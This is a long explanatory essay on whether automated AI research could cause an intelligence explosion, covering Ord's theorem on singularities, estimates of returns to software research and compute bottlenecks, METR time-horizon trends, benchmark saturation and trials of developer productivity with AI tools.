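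Suppose each round of self-improvement adds A² to an AI's capability, A, which starts at 1. In the corresponding continuous equation, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity after one unit of time. In discrete rounds, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is extremely fast, but each round adds a finite amount, and if every round takes the same time, only a finite number can happen before any given date. A therefore cannot reach infinity in finite time, which is what a singularity would require, however large the improvement in each round.

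Ord's theorem covers rounds of varying length, and he calls the length of a round its generation time. A singularity occurs if and only if the sum of all the generation times is finite and the sum of the improvements from each round has no upper limit.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish by any date, and finitely many finite improvements cannot make A infinite, however large they are. If the total improvement is limited, A stays below a fixed level, however quickly the rounds finish. If infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period and their total improvement has no limit, A passes every level before the period ends.

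Two of Ord's examples show that a mathematical singularity is a poor test of whether growth is dangerously fast. Both are loops that start with A at 1. In the first, round n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. This loop has no singularity, because the times add up to infinity, yet A is more than 600 digits long after four rounds, which take about two units of time. In the second, round n takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and adds only 1/n to A. This loop has a singularity, but A reaches only about 11 after ten units of time and takes about 100 to become infinite.

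The sequence based on Solomonoff's model shows the effect of a minimum generation time most clearly. Each round doubles capability, and the rounds take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on. If no round can take less than three months, roughly the time needed to train a new leading model, the rounds stop getting shorter once they reach that length.

| Time since the start | Capability with no minimum | Capability with a three-month minimum |
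|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 3 years | 4-fold | 4-fold |
| 3.5 years | 8-fold | 8-fold |
| 3.75 years | 16-fold | 16-fold |
| 4 years | Infinite | 32-fold |
| 5 years | | 512-fold |

If the doubling time cannot fall below three months, capability is only 32 times its starting level at year four. After that it grows 16-fold a year.

Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. An AI may take only seconds to rewrite the software tools around it, but he expects this loop to run out of improvements quickly unless the underlying model also gets better. Improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print computer chips could take decades.

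He thinks that in a plausible explosion, progress would at first grow exponentially, driven by humans. As AI did more of the work, each round of improvement would take less time, and growth would be faster than exponential. Once the rounds could get no shorter, growth would become exponential again, at a much higher rate, and later level off as the room for improvement ran out. It could level off well before any ultimate limit of intelligence, because of limits in the chips or the type of algorithm, or a lack of training data.

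The theorem does not determine how short a round can become. If rounds shrank to a day and each still doubled capability, capability would grow more than a thousandfold in ten days. That would be a sudden takeoff by any reasonable standard, even though the growth would be exponential, with no singularity.

Ord warns against taking comfort from his result, because even a tenfold speed-up of research that left the shape of the curve unchanged would bring many of the same dangers. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said that self-improvement probably would not cause an intelligence explosion, but stressed the word "probably".

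### What a few years of measurements can show

The two columns in the table are identical for the first three years and nine months. Someone with perfect records of capability from that period could not use them to tell whether the next quarter would bring infinite capability or one more doubling. The outcome depends entirely on how short the next rounds can be.

Ord shows that this problem is general. A singularity depends on how growth behaves at every level of A, including levels that AI has not reached, so forecasters cannot use measurements over a finite period to confirm an explosion or rule one out unless they already know the form of the equation. In his example, A grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Someone who assumed a power law would infer a singularity. But if growth kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would be about 300 times as large after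 a year and would never become infinite. Slow growth does not rule out a singularity either, because the exponent could rise later.

The exponent could also fall. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures the strength of the loop by the percentage rise in dA/dt that follows a 1% rise in A. This number corresponds to m, but the paper allows it to change. It can exceed 1 for a while and then drop, which the paper calls a growth spurt.

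An AI may be able to improve only one of two processes needed to train a model. If the two cost the same at the start, making one of them free only halves the total cost. Progress could accelerate while the AI improves that process, then stall because of the other. Some parts of the work also have little room for improvement. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

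Larger gains in each generation do not by themselves show that a singularity is coming. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next one arrive sooner, and that the cost of checking new systems may rise. A company's published results could look much the same whether it made one large gain after a year's work or a series of smaller gains at shrinking intervals, but only the second pattern could lead to a singularity.

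Ord still treats a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He also recommends looking at how the exponent is changing and how far the generation time can fall, and suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times. But measurements of AI capability are rough, and tiny differences near the border between slowing down and speeding up change the long-run result.

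### How the choice of measure can create an explosion

The models require a number for A, but intelligence has no natural unit. People who agreed on how to rank all AI systems could still disagree about how far apart the systems are.

Researchers usually rate chess programs on the Elo scale, where their scores have risen in roughly a straight line. But Elo is logarithmic, so every 400-point gain multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. Measured by those odds, the same programs have improved exponentially. As Ord points out, the claim that chess AI improves only linearly depends on the choice of scale.

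A logarithmic scale can make accelerating growth look steady, but it cannot hide a true singularity, because if A goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm. Other changes of scale can hide a singularity or create one. For example, an AI might improve from completing 99% of its tasks to completing 99.9% and then 100%. On average it would fail once in 100 tasks, then once in 1,000, and then never. Its capability would become infinite if measured by the number of tasks between failures, even though its success rate rose by only one percentage point.

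Physicists met a similar problem in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, which contained an infinity at the edge. They took decades to establish that this infinity came from the coordinates and had no physical reality. Ord thinks an AI measure could contain a similarly harmless infinity. His example is METR's time horizon, which could become infinite if an AI were perfectly reliable at the kind of computer tasks tested, even if it still could not learn continually or think creatively.

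Efficiency, the quantity in most of the models, has a similar weakness. Unlimited computing power would solve many problems, but perhaps not those whose answers can't be checked automatically, because much recent training has depended on such checks. AI could therefore remain worse than people at some kinds of work even after an explosion in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues likewise show that the narrow abilities that improve algorithms could accelerate without the broad abilities that matter to the economy.

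### What the models leave out

The simple derivation of m treats research as a single kind of work that AI can do in full. Real research consists of many tasks, which AI takes over at different times. In a version that Jones describes, growth explodes once the automated share of research tasks reaches β, so if β were two-thirds, automating two-thirds of the tasks would be enough. Jones also notes that computers, lasers and the internet have been automating parts of research for a century or more, yet US growth has not risen.

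One explanation is that the tasks still left to humans limit overall progress. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the standard model implies enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates the share of tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of computing capacity, and an explosion requires both to rise fast enough. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks, and no task can substitute for another. Human researchers can then raise total output at most tenfold by concentrating on the remaining 10%, however cheap AI labour becomes. If AI learns new tasks but does not become more efficient, a fixed stock of chips has to be spread across more and more tasks.

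Tadepalli's model includes the chips that run AI researchers but not those needed to train new models and test ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that extra research labour substitutes well for computing capacity in its baseline model, but hardly at all in a version that accounts for the growing size of experiments on leading models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that a shortage of training data may slow software progress.

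Other factors left out of these models could make the loop stronger. Useful AI earns money, which pays for more chips and more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect, along with the help that progress in one field of research gives to others. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The simulation might describe several years of rapid acceleration well. The singularity itself, where the model reaches infinity, is less believable, because by Ord's theorem it would require rounds of improvement that take almost no time.

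Most of the equations also put no upper limit on A. Jones notes that if there is a best possible idea, automated research would reach it in finite time, and progress in ideas would then stop. Nobody knows how far above today's AI such a limit would lie, so it could keep an explosion small or barely restrict it.

The six years in that simulation begin once software research is fully automated, and the four years in the sequence based on Solomonoff's model begin once AI can do the work of human computer scientists. To predict a calendar year, forecasters have to estimate separately when the starting point will be reached, as the AI Futures Project does in its own model. A five-year error in that estimate shifts the whole curve by five years, even if every exponent is right.

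## Estimates of how strong the feedback loop is

On a fixed stock of chips, fully automated research speeds up if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1 and fades if they are below 1. Here r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers have estimated r from the history of software, but most of their estimates are so close to 1, and so uncertain, that either outcome remains possible.

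### The difference between 1.2 and 0.8

Suppose AI has just taken over all software research, the stock of chips stays fixed, efficiency first doubles in six months, and λ is 0.6. If β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. If β is 0.75, then r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11% more time.

| Doublings completed | Gain in efficiency | Time if r is 1.2 | Time if r is 0.8 |
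|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 6 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 8-fold | 17 months | 20 months |
| 5 | 32-fold | 26 months | 37 months |
| 10 | About 1,000-fold | 45 months | 100 months |
| 20 | About 1,000,000-fold | 67 months | 32 years |

If r is 1.2, the tenth doubling takes about three months, and the equation reaches infinity after about 90 months. If r is 0.8, the tenth doubling takes about 15 months, and progress keeps slowing. But after three doublings the two cases are only about three months apart, so even people inside the company would struggle to tell them apart early on.

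An r above 1 is not enough to produce a sudden takeoff. In this example, a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) takes almost four years even with r at 1.2. The length of the first doubling matters at least as much. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, ten doublings would take about seven and a half months with r at 1.2, and about 17 months with r at 0.8.

Even a feedback loop that is bound to fade can produce a year of very fast progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example that assumes r is 0.7, the first doubling takes one month and no work is duplicated. The first five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year before progress slows further. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly comparable to the current yearly improvement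 in leading AI systems from software, chips and spending combined.

### Estimates from existing software

The most detailed estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In *Estimating Idea Production*, its researchers Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) compared several statistical methods for measuring how research effort turns into progress. The basic idea is to estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if efficiency grows by 28% a year and effort by 7%, r is about 4.

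Their best data concern Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers measure how much each update improves its rating, and the researchers converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured research effort by counting the tests developers ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the result as 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the 95% range runs from about 0.5 to 1.1.

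| Type of software | Central estimate of r | Data on progress |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish chess program | 0.83 | Measured gain from each update |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 | One average growth rate |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | One average growth rate |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | One average growth rate |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | One average growth rate |

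For every type except chess, the researchers combined a single growth rate for efficiency with a count of people publishing in the field and fairly vague starting assumptions. None of those four estimates is statistically significantly above 1. For image recognition, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, which contains both cases in the worked example and is four times as wide as the gap between them.

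Some of the data also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The simple model depends on how much computing it takes to run an AI researcher, but the image-recognition figure measures the computing needed for training, and the reinforcement-learning figure measures how much data a system needs. Epoch AI gives most weight to chess because the data are best. Forethought gives more weight to image recognition because it resembles today's leading AI more closely, and reports that a preliminary Epoch AI analysis of language models found an r at least as high.

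Eth and Davidson then adjust the figures by judgement. They think r might double because better training methods combine with later improvements, such as fine-tuning and the software tools around a model, and might double again because efficiency measures miss new abilities. Their best guess is therefore between 1 and 4. They cut this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips, because all the historical data come from years when computing capacity was growing fast. No measurement determines the size of any of these adjustments, and if the last one were slightly larger or smaller, most of the range could move to the other side of 1.

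Research on AI software appears to have much higher returns than research in general. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.32 for the whole US economy and obtained about 0.25 when it repeated the calculation. That makes a feedback loop more plausible in software than in most other industries. Forethought adds that r will fall as software nears its limits, so r will be higher if AI can do all the research sooner.

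### Whether AI researchers can replace computing capacity

AI systems that do research need chips to test their ideas as well as to run on. If a company had a million of these AI researchers but no extra chips for experiments, many might have to wait for results. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce computing and total research effort can keep growing, but if it is below 1, the supply of computing caps what any number of researchers can achieve.

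The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a case with σ at about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times. If researchers and computing have equal weight in the formula, the ceiling is only 2-fold when σ is 0.5, but about 1,000-fold when σ is 0.91. A 30-fold ceiling would prevent a singularity, but one month at that speed would bring as much progress as two and a half years at the old pace. A sudden takeoff could therefore still happen even if a computing bottleneck rules out infinite growth.

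In an intermediate case, where σ equals 1, computing sets no ceiling but reduces the value of extra researchers. The effective r is then the original r multiplied by labour's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. With that share, the image-recognition estimate of 1.4 would fall to about 0.5, and the original r would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate.

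Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ at AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They examined how research computing per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. A strong shift towards computing would suggest that companies can easily replace employees with computing and vice versa.

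The baseline model gives a σ of 2.58 because computing became far cheaper relative to researchers, and companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of spending. The alternative model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages because the models kept growing, yet companies devoted a rising share of spending to experiments. This model therefore gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

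So the same fall in the wage share suggests that σ is above 1 if researchers need computing in general, which became cheaper, but below 1 if they need large experiments, which became more expensive. The loop runs away if σ and r are both above 1. If σ is below 1, it runs away only if each advance makes further advances so much easier that even a fixed team of humans would produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

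Their data cannot settle which model is right. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training, in every year. That fraction comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio would do little harm if it stayed constant, but assuming that it did also means assuming that each company always had enough computing for the same number of large experiments. That leaves little variation from which to learn how companies trade experiments off against staff.

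The baseline result is also fragile. Whitfill and Wu call their alternative results qualitatively similar, but σ fell from above 1 (2.58) to below 1 (0.89) when they calculated computing prices in another way.

The disagreement therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing. Better software reduces the computing that experiments need, and abundant AI researchers could design them more carefully, catch errors beforehand and stop them as soon as the answer is clear. In Whitfill and Wu's alternative model, however, a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change whether the loop runs away. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from ever smaller experiments.

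Henry Josephson and his team at the University of Chicago found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing to discover and check, which supports the need for large experiments. A related problem, described by Cunningham and colleagues, is that some better algorithms help only very large models. In their extreme example, a company with 1,000 units of training computing benefits from better algorithms until efficiency also reaches 1,000, after which capability stops rising until the company gets more chips. In that case, automated researchers might produce a burst of progress and then have to wait for hardware.

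### How far today's loop is from sustaining itself

All these estimates of r imagine a future in which AI does the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the present loop, with people still in it, is strong enough to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. Its strength is the product of three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1:

(returns to research) × (extra research effort from more capable AI) × (extra capability from more efficient algorithms)

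They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and computing capacity were all roughly tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points. The threshold is therefore an increase in research effort of about 15% per point, because seven such increases roughly triple research effort, which is just enough to triple efficiency again.

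The actual figure is probably lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points, so the loop would have to be about 1.7 times stronger to sustain itself. The fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and doing human tasks faster does not speed up research as a whole by the same factor.

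The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, and he uses Cunningham and colleagues' model to illustrate the loop's strength. He accepts that AI already outperforms people in some narrow fields and helps improve itself. But he argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that impressive AI statistics lead to much smaller practical gains, and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. He still expects very rapid progress compared with other technologies.

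Lower productivity figures can reproduce Naam's range. With the other two quantities unchanged, the loop is five to ten times too weak if each ECI point adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort. Over 16 points, that makes researchers about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, instead of four times. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers put AI's benefit at 1.4 to 2 times, which would make the loop about three and a half to seven times too weak. Naam's estimate is therefore reasonable for someone who distrusts Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity.

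The result depends just as heavily on the returns to research. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the threshold changes greatly depending on which one is used in their calculation. The table assumes that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
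|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training of small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (initial training of the largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the figure they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

At 9% a point, the last row is the only one where the loop already sustains itself. With the METR survey's figures, it doesn't sustain itself in any row. Research effort may also be growing much faster than threefold, which would reduce the returns. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

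Naam's point about exponentially growing resources fits these numbers but is not strong evidence against a runaway loop. When r is 1 and humans supply the effort, tripling efficiency requires tripling the effort. The open question is whether AI will supply that increase. With full automation, an r of exactly 1 would put the loop at the threshold for running away, ignoring limits on computing. Today's loop could be several times too weak to run away mainly because people still do so much of the work.

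Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration, though his essay appeared before METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. That estimate makes AI's contribution harder to dismiss, but AI could make research permanently twice as fast without each gain leading to a larger one.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, thinks AI's contribution will grow quickly because AI research is easy to check. He bases this view partly on AI's recent progress in fields where computers can verify answers (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He also addresses several doubts that overlap with Naam's (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

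One objection is that AI excels only at narrow tasks. Patel agrees, saying that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. But he adds that GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at almost everything, and he expects automated research to produce that much progress again in a single year. Advances made for one purpose often help with others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it later proved useful for generating images.

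Another objection, from the X user Cindy Wu, is that researchers must first turn vague goals into measures that an AI can't game, and that this is most of the work. Patel replies that researchers already have one excellent measure, which is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He suggests others, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Progress might also depend on better data, which AI researchers can't simply invent. In a study of datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, Patel and his collaborators found that data explained more of the improvement in initial training than model design did. But most of the better data came from improved filtering and AI-generated text, and AI researchers can work on both.

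These replies weaken the claim that AI research is too vague to automate. They are less effective against Naam's calculation, because Patel does not estimate how much extra research effort each gain in capability brings, and a task can be easy to check but take a lot of resources to test. Patel's examples show that narrow methods have spread before, but not that they will spread fast enough to keep the loop accelerating.

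Two members of Cunningham's team, writing for METR (2026), call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. They regard the effect of more capable AI on the pace of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link. This effect is probably growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Companies could measure part of it by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of staff and computing. They could also ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both, which would be cheaper. As of September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues had found no public data on how much any laboratory spends on running AI for its own research.

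## Evidence from benchmarks and productivity experiments

Published tests show AI improving very quickly along a fairly steady trend, which became steeper around 2024. Scores on a few individual benchmarks have risen from near zero to near the maximum in about a year, but steady progress can look like a sudden jump when a test has a fixed maximum score. These results don't measure how much AI speeds up AI research. Experiments on working programmers come closer, though they have become harder to run as AI has improved.

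### Time horizons

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 to measure AI capability in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful completion times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. The AI usually works several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

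An AI with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do every task that takes a professional two hours. METR's test tasks come mainly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. The people METR times know no more about a project than a new employee would, so staff who know the project might finish sooner. Even within the test, a task's length doesn't fully determine whether an AI can do it. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

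METR's first measurements showed time horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, it enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, or 3.6-fold growth a year, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), but recent growth looked faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days with the new tasks and 165 with the old ones. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days with the new tasks, or 17-fold growth a year, and 109 with the old ones. METR updated its measurements again in November 2026, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the latest doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

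| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last step in the table, from 5.3 to 12 hours, is close to the trend, although it looks large. At one doubling every 89 days, it would take about 104 days. Opus 4.6 came about 75 days after Opus 4.5, so it was roughly a month early, far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a jump. But the range for Opus 4.6 is wide enough that it might represent no progress at all, or have been about eight months early.

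The range is wide because METR was running out of difficult tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. When an AI solves most of the longest tasks, the test provides little evidence of the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already described the enlarged test as "nearly saturated". In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

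The November update added much longer tasks. Faisal, relaying a report by The Information, writes that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is well above the forecast Cotra (2026) discusses in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January, allowing for a faster trend, she had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Less than two months later, she called her software forecasts much too conservative.

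### Whether the trend is getting steeper

The faster growth in METR's time horizons since 2024 is unlikely to be a quirk of its tasks. The post *METR Time Horizons* notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. Using models released up to March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. The later speed-up could be a single change to a steeper exponential, or the start of faster-than-exponential growth. Forecasters get very different dates for the same milestone depending on which trend they extend.

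Equal multiples of the time horizon may also represent unequal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for them. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models' horizons passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may account for some of the rapid growth in 2024 but can't explain growth at the much longer horizons models have reached since.

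The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon of any particular model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Typical differences between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but such an error would change every model's horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time would be wrong if METR had timed more capable people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

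Companies could also raise their models' measured time horizons by training them on similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most for the models it discusses, so solving one or two more would raise a model's horizon considerably. Most of those tasks involved cybersecurity contests or machine learning, which companies already train their models to do. They probably do so for commercial reasons, but the measured horizons may still overstate how fast AI is improving at work that gets less attention.

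### Why some benchmarks leap

Scores on some individual benchmarks have risen much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made up of interactive environments. When it launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment and leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

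FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, had a similar history. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. The news outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

A percentage score can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose all the problems on a test are equally hard, and an AI's odds of solving each one rise tenfold every four months.

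| Months since the start | Odds of solving a problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 8 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 12 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 20 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 24 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The odds improve at the same rate for two years, but the score rises 82 points between months 8 and 16 and only 9 points in each of the other eight-month periods. At a steady rate, the FrontierMath rise from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months would require the odds to increase tenfold about every five months. Steady progress could therefore have produced the leap, but this calculation uses only the first and last scores, so it can't establish whether progress was in fact steady.

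Tasks with many steps produce the same effect. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 100-step task less than 1% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete 37% of such tasks, and at 99.9%, about 90%. A small and perhaps predictable gain in reliability per step can therefore turn an AI that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds.

A composite index such as ECI rises more smoothly than a single benchmark because it combines easy and hard tests, and the hard ones can still show improvement after models reach the maximum score on the easy ones. The index has followed a steeper line since 2024, but it has shown no jump comparable to the one on ARC-AGI-3.

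Still, a smooth composite index is not strong evidence against a sudden takeoff. In eight months, AI went from failing almost completely on ARC-AGI-3 to scoring 70%. If its ability to run a whole research project improved as quickly, a company could automate much of its research within months while the index stayed on trend.

### Performance on less tidy work

AI does worse on work that a computer cannot easily mark. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks from the update that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models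 were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Deciding what to study next also requires judgement, and it may take months to find out whether a decision was good. Companies therefore can't train models to make these decisions as easily as they train them to write code that passes a test. This judgement is part of the research taste that an Automated Coder may still lack.

High benchmark scores don't guarantee that a model can do an ordinary job. Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including the two models with the highest ECI scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

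Naam (2026) measures this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by comparing time horizons from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs in their own work. At 80% reliability, the benchmark horizons for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the benchmark trend.

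The comparison is rough because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from ECI scores. He also acknowledges the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. If a quarter of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect AI could not succeed 80% of the time, so the horizon would stay short however much AI improved. His figures are still a good reason not to assume that an AI with a one-week horizon on METR's test can do a week of a researcher's job.

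### METR's trials with software developers

METR says that converting a time horizon into a research speed-up would also require measuring the time people spend writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its work. A trial with real developers includes all of this time. METR ran its first such trial between February and June 2025 with experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks they planned to do anyway. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, and the developers recorded how long the work took.

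In a METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools from early 2025, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster. METR has since concluded that newer AI speeds developers up.

METR began a follow-up trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result clearly shows that AI saved time.

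The real benefit was probably larger than measured, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20.

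Leaving out a single task like that can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has one such task, which takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI, and ten others that take an hour each either way. AI cuts the total from 30 hours to 12, which makes the developer 2.5 times as fast. If the developer submits only the ten short tasks, the trial will show no benefit.

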